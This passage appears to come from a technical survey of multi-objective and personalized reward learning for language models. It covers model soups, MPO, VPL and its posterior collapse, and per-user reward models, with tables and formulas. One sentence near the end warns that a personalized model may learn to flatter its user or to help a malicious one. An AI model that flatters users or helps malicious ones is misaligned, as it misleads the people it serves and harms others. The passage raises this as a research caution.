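*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the failure in the two-parameter example by training each ingredient on a mixture in which one reward dominates, rather than on a single reward. With an 80/20 mixture, the ingredients in the example would be at about (0.88, 0) and (0, −0.88). Their midpoint would score −3.33 on both rewards, compared with −5 for the ordinary soup and −3.2 for the optimum.

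The method does worse than an ordinary soup when a user cares about only one reward. If that is the first reward, the method has to undo the mixing by using coefficients of 4/3 and −1/3, and the result scores −0.62 on that reward. An ordinary soup would use the first expert alone and score 0.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 7B (the first three rows below) and T5-large, a smaller model. They define hypervolume the other way round, so higher is better:

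| Rewards traded off | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factual and relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Complete and relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual and complete | 0.17 | 0.20 |

In a test with three rewards, scalarization beat ordinary soups across the front, and Bone Soups beat scalarization. Xie and colleagues also push the merged model farther from its starting point, by an amount tuned on validation data, and some of the improvement may come from this separate step. The correction to the coefficients also matters. When they merged the same ingredients using the user's weights directly, the result was worse than an ordinary soup on one of three trade-offs and only slightly better on the other two.

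Another remedy is to merge during training as well as after it. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, train the experts for some number of steps, average them, restart every expert from the average, and repeat. Averaging after every step amounts to scalarization, because the average of the experts' updates is the update for the averaged reward. Averaging only once, at the end, gives a rewarded soup. On Reddit summaries with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, averaging every 40 steps scored 0.485, an ordinary soup 0.473 and scalarization 0.453. Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of coefficients for each of the two merging methods and kept the best, which gave both an advantage over scalarization. Merging during training also requires choosing the coefficients before training starts, so it gives up the main attraction of a soup,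 which is that they can be chosen afterward.

### When the straight line itself breaks

In the two-parameter example, the soups were disappointing but still better than a coin flip. Recent work has found cases where merging fails more badly. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) merged a mathematics expert with a coding expert, both built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. As they raised the coding expert's share, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from about 85% to below 50%, and no merged model matched both experts. When they merged a model trained to reason at length with one trained to answer briefly, the result behaved like whichever model had the larger share, regardless of the instructions. Training each model on a 70/30 mix of the two kinds of data before merging largely fixed both problems. These models learned from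 worked examples rather than preference rewards, so the results suggest that soups could fail in similar ways but don't test this directly.

Longer training can also push experts apart. Rame and colleagues doubled the training steps and saw no harm. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured how much the loss rises between two experts. This barrier grew with training time but stayed moderate even at five times the baseline duration, which the paper attributes to LoRA limiting how far an expert can move.

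Whether models connect smoothly also depends on how they were trained. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026), models trained by some methods did, but interpolating between one trained with DPO and one trained with a method called RIFT destroyed the ability to solve the test problems. Connectivity can also hold on one measure and fail on another. When *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) averaged a fine-tuned reward model with its starting point, accuracy at predicting preferences stayed above the straight line between the two models' scores, while visual understanding fell below it.

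*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) merged two generators of driving scenarios, one trained to produce dangerous situations and the other realistic ones, and the merged models achieved better trade-offs than choosing between the two generators at random. A developer can't tell in advance whether merging will beat random choice, but can easily check by scoring a few merged models on each reward.

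### Multiplying probabilities instead of averaging parameters

Wang and colleagues avoid the question of connectivity altogether. Their method, MPO (Mixing Preference Optimization), leaves the experts' parameters alone and combines the probabilities they give to each response:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\mu_i}$$

This works because the KL penalty makes each expert the reference model times $e^{r_i/\lambda}$, rescaled to sum to 1. Raising each expert to the power $\mu_i$ and multiplying them gives the reference model times $e^{\sum_i \mu_i r_i/\lambda}$, which is the policy that scalarization aims for. No further training is needed if the experts are optimal and share a reference model and a value of $\lambda$.

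In the 80/20 example with $\lambda = 0.05$, the majority's policy has log-odds of +12.4 in favor of the detailed answer, and the minority's has −58.9. Averaging these with weights 0.8 and 0.2 gives log-odds of −1.9, or a 13% chance of the detailed answer, which is the same as training on the averaged reward gap.

This method takes more memory and computation than a soup, which is a single network, because every expert has to stay in memory and score each response. The formula also applies to whole responses, but language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so multiplying the experts' token probabilities and rescaling at every step only approximates it.

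When nobody has supplied weights, MPO can choose the ones that solve the max–min problem. Wang and colleagues compared this version with an equal-weight soup and with MaxMin-RLHF on Qwen 2.5-7B, using rewards for being helpful, harmless and humorous. GPT models judged the answers against those of the reference model. The table gives each method's lowest win rate across the three qualities, and the average of the three, in percent:

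| | Lowest, λ = 0.1 | Average, λ = 0.1 | Lowest, λ = 0.5 | Average, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 44.8 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 50.7 | 46.1 | 51.6 |
| MPO | 46.3 | 51.2 | 53.1 | 55.0 |

MPO, which optimizes the minimum score, has the highest minimum in both settings. The soup has the higher average with the weaker penalty. The soup used equal coefficients and MPO used tuned ones, so we can't tell from this comparison whether multiplying probabilities is better than averaging parameters. At $\lambda = 0.1$, MPO gave the humorous expert a weight of almost zero, because the harmless expert already scored well enough on humor.

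### Whose rewards, and who sets the coefficients?

A reward for factual accuracy measures a quality of the text, not the preferences of a group of people. Rewarded soups suit readers who differ only in how much each quality matters to them. Readers who want opposite things need opposing rewards, and Rame and colleagues expect the method to have trouble combining those.

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) avoids part of this problem. It uses three pairs of opposing preferences, such as concise or informative, which later appeared in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments. It trains a separate policy for each of the six preferences, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. A user picks one preference from each pair, and the method averages the three corresponding policies, so it never has to merge opposites such as "concise" and "informative".

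The main competitor was one model trained on all eight combinations, with the user's preferences written into the prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the soups won 55.2% of their comparisons against all the other methods, and the prompted model won 52.5%. With human judges, the soups won 55.3% and the prompted model won 58.7%. When the two were compared directly, GPT-4 favored the soups 53% of the time, and people favored the prompted model 56% of the time. The GPT-4 result is barely distinguishable from an even split, since it rests on at most 400 comparisons.

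The soups have a clearer advantage when new preferences are added. When Jang and colleagues added the styles "sassy" and "sarcastic", the soups needed two new policies, while the prompted model needed retraining on all 16 combinations. With ten pairs of preferences, the soups would need 20 policies, and the prompted model would have to cover 1,024 combinations.

In Jang and colleagues' method, users state what they want. Rame and colleagues instead try many coefficients and keep the soup that scores best on the user's reward, which works only if someone can measure that reward. In their captioning test, setting the coefficients equal to the weights the user gives each reward worked nearly as well, but few people could say whether they weight accuracy at 0.6 or 0.7.

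Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe two ways to ask less of the user. One learns the weights from data, including which objective people choose to give feedback on. The other prepares a small portfolio of policies for decision-makers to compare. For each of a wide range of ways to combine the rewards, at least one policy in the portfolio is close to optimal. They also have a nearly training-free method for goals that aren't weighted sums, such as raising the lowest reward. Rame and colleagues' lemma doesn't cover such goals. All three methods still depend on the developer having trained for the right qualities. For example, no mixture of Jang and colleagues' original six policies was designed to serve a user who wanted sarcasm.

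## Can a reward model learn what one person prefers from a few comparisons?

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), which infers a user's reward from a few of that user's own comparisons. VPL needs no demographic data or list of possible preferences.

### From a few choices to a personal reward

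Suppose a new user arrives in the 80/20 example. Before the user answers anything, the chance that they belong to the minority is 20%. Minority members pick the concise answer 95% of the time and majority members 35% of the time, so one concise choice raises that chance to 40% and a second raises it to 65%. After three, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95^3}{0.2 \times 0.95^3 + 0.8 \times 0.35^3} \approx 0.83$$

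The best prediction is now a 15% chance that this user will choose the detailed answer next time, compared with 53% under the pooled reward.

This calculation assumes that we already know the groups and how each one chooses. VPL has to learn users' preferences from data. It describes each user by an unobserved (latent) variable $z$, a vector of several hundred numbers, rather than sorting people into a fixed number of groups. An encoder network takes the user's labeled pairs and outputs a normal distribution over $z$, whose variance shows how uncertain the inference is. The reward model then takes a sample of $z$ as an extra input, so $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y,z)$.

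Fitting this model exactly would mean averaging over every possible $z$, which is intractable. VPL instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_h)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

The outer average runs over users $h$, and $D_h$ is the set of comparisons from user $h$. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, except that the rewards depend on $z$. It trains the encoder and the reward model together, because $z$ raises this term only if it helps predict the user's choices. The second term is a KL penalty, separate from the one on the policy. It penalizes the encoder for moving its distribution $q$ away from a standard starting distribution $p$, which helps prevent it from inferring too much from a few answers. When the weight $\kappa$ is 1, the whole expression is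 a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

Once the reward model is ready, the developer trains a policy that also takes $z$ as input, using many sampled values of $z$. A new user answers a few questions, the encoder turns the answers into a $z$, and the policy adapts without further training.

### Putting users on one scale and choosing the questions

Comparisons don't fix the scale of rewards across users, and Poddar and colleagues found that different values of $z$ gave rewards of vastly different sizes. Users with large rewards then dominate the training of the shared policy. Their fix replaces each reward with the average probability that this user would prefer the response to others in the data:

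$$\tilde r(x,y,z) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y,z) - r(x,y',z)\big)\big]$$

This always lies between 0 and 1. It is effectively a Borda count for one person, so it no longer mixes different people's votes, but it still compresses strong preferences. If the comparison set in the 80/20 example contains both answers equally often, the majority's gap becomes 0.15 and the minority's −0.45. The minority's gap is now three times as large as the majority's, down from almost five times before the fix.

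Some questions also reveal more than others. VPL searches for the set of questions whose answers would give the most information about $z$. A question that everyone answers the same way gives no information. In the 80/20 example, one choice between the detailed and concise answers removes on average 27% of the uncertainty about a user's group. Poddar and colleagues select the questions once, after training, and ask every new user the same ones. In a simulated navigation task, questions chosen this way worked as well as twice as many random ones, but they did not test this on language models.

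### What the first experiments found

In simulated robot tasks, such as putting a bowl where a particular user wants it, policies trained with VPL succeeded more often than policies trained on a single reward.

For language, Poddar and colleagues built UltraFeedback-P from a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored responses on several qualities. Each simulated user cares about one quality and always chooses the response with the higher score on it. One version has two types of user, who value helpfulness or honesty. The other adds users who value truthfulness or following instructions. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, the reward models predicted these percentages of choices correctly:

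| | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 49.8 | 53.5 |
| VPL | 74.8 | 61.5 |

The single reward scored 49.8% because Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which all users agreed. With two types of user, any answer that is right for one type is then wrong for the other. The filtering also makes it unusually easy to infer a user's type. These users never make mistakes and the two types disagree on every remaining pair, so one answer is in principle enough, and VPL had eight.

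With four types, some pairs don't distinguish one type from another, and the gain shrinks to 8 points. When Poddar and colleagues kept only the users who valued honesty, a single reward reached 77.0% and VPL 77.2%. Much of VPL's error with four types therefore probably comes from misidentifying a user's type. The language experiments tested only the reward model, so they don't show whether a chatbot trained on these rewards would give better answers.

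### When the reward model ignores the user

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the language tests with newer models and found that VPL often learned nothing about users at all. The encoder produced the same distribution whatever the user had chosen, a failure known as posterior collapse. These are their accuracies with Llama-3.2-3B, in percent:

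| | Two types | Four types |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 62.3 | 57.1 |
| VPL | 62.4 | 57.0 |
| Swap-guided method | 63.3 | 61.6 |

Kim and Kim give two reasons for the collapse. First, compressing several long, ambiguous text comparisons into one vector is hard, so $z$ is mostly noise early in training. Second, the reward model can predict many choices from the full prompt and response alone, so it learns to ignore $z$. Making $z$ informative then no longer improves the predictions, and the encoder can reduce its penalty to zero by outputting the starting distribution for everyone.

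The 80/20 example shows how weak the incentive to use $z$ can be. Knowing a user's group improves the average log-likelihood of one comparison by 0.13, while storing the group in $z$ adds at least 0.50 to the KL term. If training applies the full penalty to each comparison it predicts, ignoring the user gives a lower loss. Reducing the KL weight $\kappa$ helps in principle, but Kim and Kim tried weights between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, and with four types VPL collapsed at all of them, so the penalty alone can't explain the collapse. Avoiding collapse also doesn't guarantee better predictions. In the two-type results above, most of the numbers in $z$ varied between users, yet VPL was no more accurate than a single reward.

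Their remedy starts from an imaginary opposite of each user, made by swapping the chosen and rejected response in every pair. In a collapsed model, the encoder gives both users the same $z$. In a healthy one, Kim and Kim noticed, the two means point in opposite directions and the variances match. They add a loss that rewards this pattern:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + 0.1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

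Here $\mu$ is the mean of the encoder's distribution, $\ell$ is the logarithm of its variance, and the cosine is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The method also reshapes the normal distribution into a more flexible one, while keeping the information that reverses under a swap separate from the rest. It also lets $z$ rescale the representation of the response, which makes $z$ harder to ignore. The reshaping seems to matter most. With an 8-billion-parameter model and four types, it reached 59.1% by itself and about 62.1% with either of the other parts, while the other two parts without it reached 56.9%.

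With four types but only two to four comparisons per user instead of up to eight, the swap-guided method scored 58.1% and a single reward model scored 56.9%. The swap-guided method's lead fell from 4.5 points to 1.2, even though VPL was meant for users who make only a few comparisons.

With two user types, the single-reward baseline scored 49.8% in Poddar and colleagues' paper and 62.3% in Kim and Kim's. The second score is probably higher because Kim and Kim kept the pairs on which users agree, which a single reward can get right. They mention no filtering, and their two datasets contain exactly the same number of comparisons per user type, which would be unlikely if they had removed those pairs from each.

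Filtering may not explain everything. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) removed the pairs on which both types of user agreed, and their single reward model still scored between 57% and 59%. Perhaps they treated ties differently. VPL scored in the same range, and two of the people who ran this test had helped develop VPL.

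### A separate model for each person

The obvious alternative is to give every user their own reward model. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, included this in a comparison of eight methods on three datasets. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models play the users. The Reddit data come from five human annotators who compared summaries, and the third dataset comes from the simulated users of Personalized Soups. The table shows five of the methods, with accuracy in percent at the largest training size:

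| | Personal-LLM | Reddit summaries | Personalized Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs with any disagreement | 87 | 49 | 100 |
| Single reward | 74 | 64 | 49 |
| VPL | 74 | 64 | 62 |
| Group preference optimization | 81 | 59 | 51 |
| One reward model per user | 86 | 62 | 80 |
| Personalized reward model | 88 | 68 | 86 |

The personalized reward model in the last row learns a vector for each user ID while also fitting what users have in common. It beats separate models everywhere, but by at most 6 points. On the Reddit summaries, the only human data here, each annotator agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time, and the best method gained 4 points over a single reward model.

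One user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The single reward model predicted this user's choices 35% of the time, which is worse than chance, while a separate model predicted them 71% of the time. VPL also scored 35%, and it matched the single reward model to the nearest percentage point for all eight users. This is consistent with posterior collapse, but Dong and colleagues did not check for it.

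These models learned from tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than an ordinary user will provide. With 30 comparisons from a new Personal-LLM user, group preference optimization did best. It trains an additional network on many users to predict choices from a few examples. Its accuracy was 83%, compared with 74% for a single reward model and 85% for separate models trained on the full data. A few comparisons can be enough when the users are simulated and consistent.

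Dong and colleagues also warn that personalization can lower scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. They started from a reward model that already did well on both, then fine-tuned it on each dataset. On the Personalized Soups data, training separate models for each user lowered the safety score from 92% to 82% and the reasoning score from 84% to 77%. But fine-tuning a single shared model on the same data lowered them to 70% and 58%. The shared model's scores also fell more on the other two datasets. So the drops probably come from fine-tuning on data that isn't focused on safety and reasoning, rather than from fitting individuals.

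A personalized model may also learn to flatter its user or to help a malicious one, a risk these tests don't measure. Poddar and colleagues suggest that designers could exclude some topics from personalization.

### Evidence from real users

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on comparisons by real people. The data came from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and about 720 participants in PRISM. The researchers kept the comparisons that automated judges disagreed about most, which should favor personalization. The typical user had 7 comparisons in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM.

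One of the methods, PAL, learns a small set of typical preference profiles and represents each user as a mixture of them. SynthesizeMe, their own method, describes the user in words. A language model guesses why the user made each choice, keeps the explanations that help predict the user's other choices, and turns them into a short persona. It can also add a few of the user's most informative past comparisons. Accuracies are in percent, for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters:

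| | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 56.7 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 60.6 | 56.7 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| Single reward | 69.0 | 68.3 | 61.7 | 64.3 |
| Single reward with personas | 69.0 | 67.3 | 61.5 | 63.1 |

The single reward model outperforms VPL and PAL in every case, but the comparison isn't quite fair because it had more training data. It can also learn from people who made too few comparisons to personalize for. The last two rows are a better comparison because both models trained on the same choices, and there adding personas made no measurable difference.

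Personalization helped more when Ryan and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict choices without fine-tuning it. Examples of the user's past choices raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. Personas alone slightly lowered accuracy on both datasets, perhaps because they were too generic. Another model compared the personas with what PRISM participants had said they wanted. It found a strong match for 56% of participants, but also for 46% to 47% when personas and participants were paired at random.

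### Words or vectors?

In PLUS, a language model summarizes the user's past conversations, and the reward model uses the summary instead of VPL's vector. Nam and colleagues train the summarizer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its summary helps the reward model predict the user's choices. They alternate between training the summarizer and training the reward model. Before training, a summary of a user who liked reading about cats might mention only a taste for short, factual statements, but after training it mentions the interest in cats.

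On the two-type version of UltraFeedback-P, PLUS scored 69.4%, compared with 58.4% for VPL and 69.1% for a reward model told each user's true type. With four types, PLUS scored 62.1%, well below the 70.6% of the model told the true types. PLUS's summaries also carried over better to new subjects. When Nam and colleagues trained the methods on users who preferred cats or dogs and tested them on users who preferred birds or rabbits, PLUS predicted 94% of the new users' choices and VPL predicted 45%.

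The advantage shrank with real people. Nam and colleagues trained on 1,000 PRISM participants and predicted their choices in conversations held out from training. PLUS scored 62.9%, VPL 60.4% and a single reward model 59.8%. All the personalized reward models did poorly on people who weren't in the training data. The summaries may still help a model write answers. When GPT-4o had a summary of a new user, its answers beat its default ones in 72% of comparisons, but the judge was a reward model trained on people's survey answers, not the people themselves.

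A summary has practical advantages over a vector, whatever its accuracy. Users can read and correct it, and a developer can give it to a model whose parameters are not public. VPL's vector, however, comes with an uncertainty estimate, which lets the method choose informative questions. PLUS has no such estimate, and its alternating training can be unstable.

A developer could also put the user's past comparisons directly in the reward model's prompt instead of summarizing them. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models' predictions depend on which response the user chose. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels, as Kim and Kim had done for VPL, and 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same. Yet including the comparisons had raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97% in one case. The models evidently used something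 in the history, perhaps the subjects the user had asked about, but mostly not the user's preferences.

Their solution, a form of test-time training, writes each comparison into a small part of the reward model's parameters:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^{+} - k^{-})^{\top}$$

Here $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the network's internal activations for the chosen and rejected responses, $v$ is a direction associated with high reward, and $\eta$ is the step size. For a new response with activations $k$, the update adds $\eta\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top k\,v$ to the layer's output. A response's reward therefore rises if it resembles what the user chose more than what they rejected, and swapping the labels reverses the effect. The update needs only one pass through the network, which takes little enough compute to repeat as new choices arrive. Accuracy rose by up to 5.85 percentage points over earlier methods.
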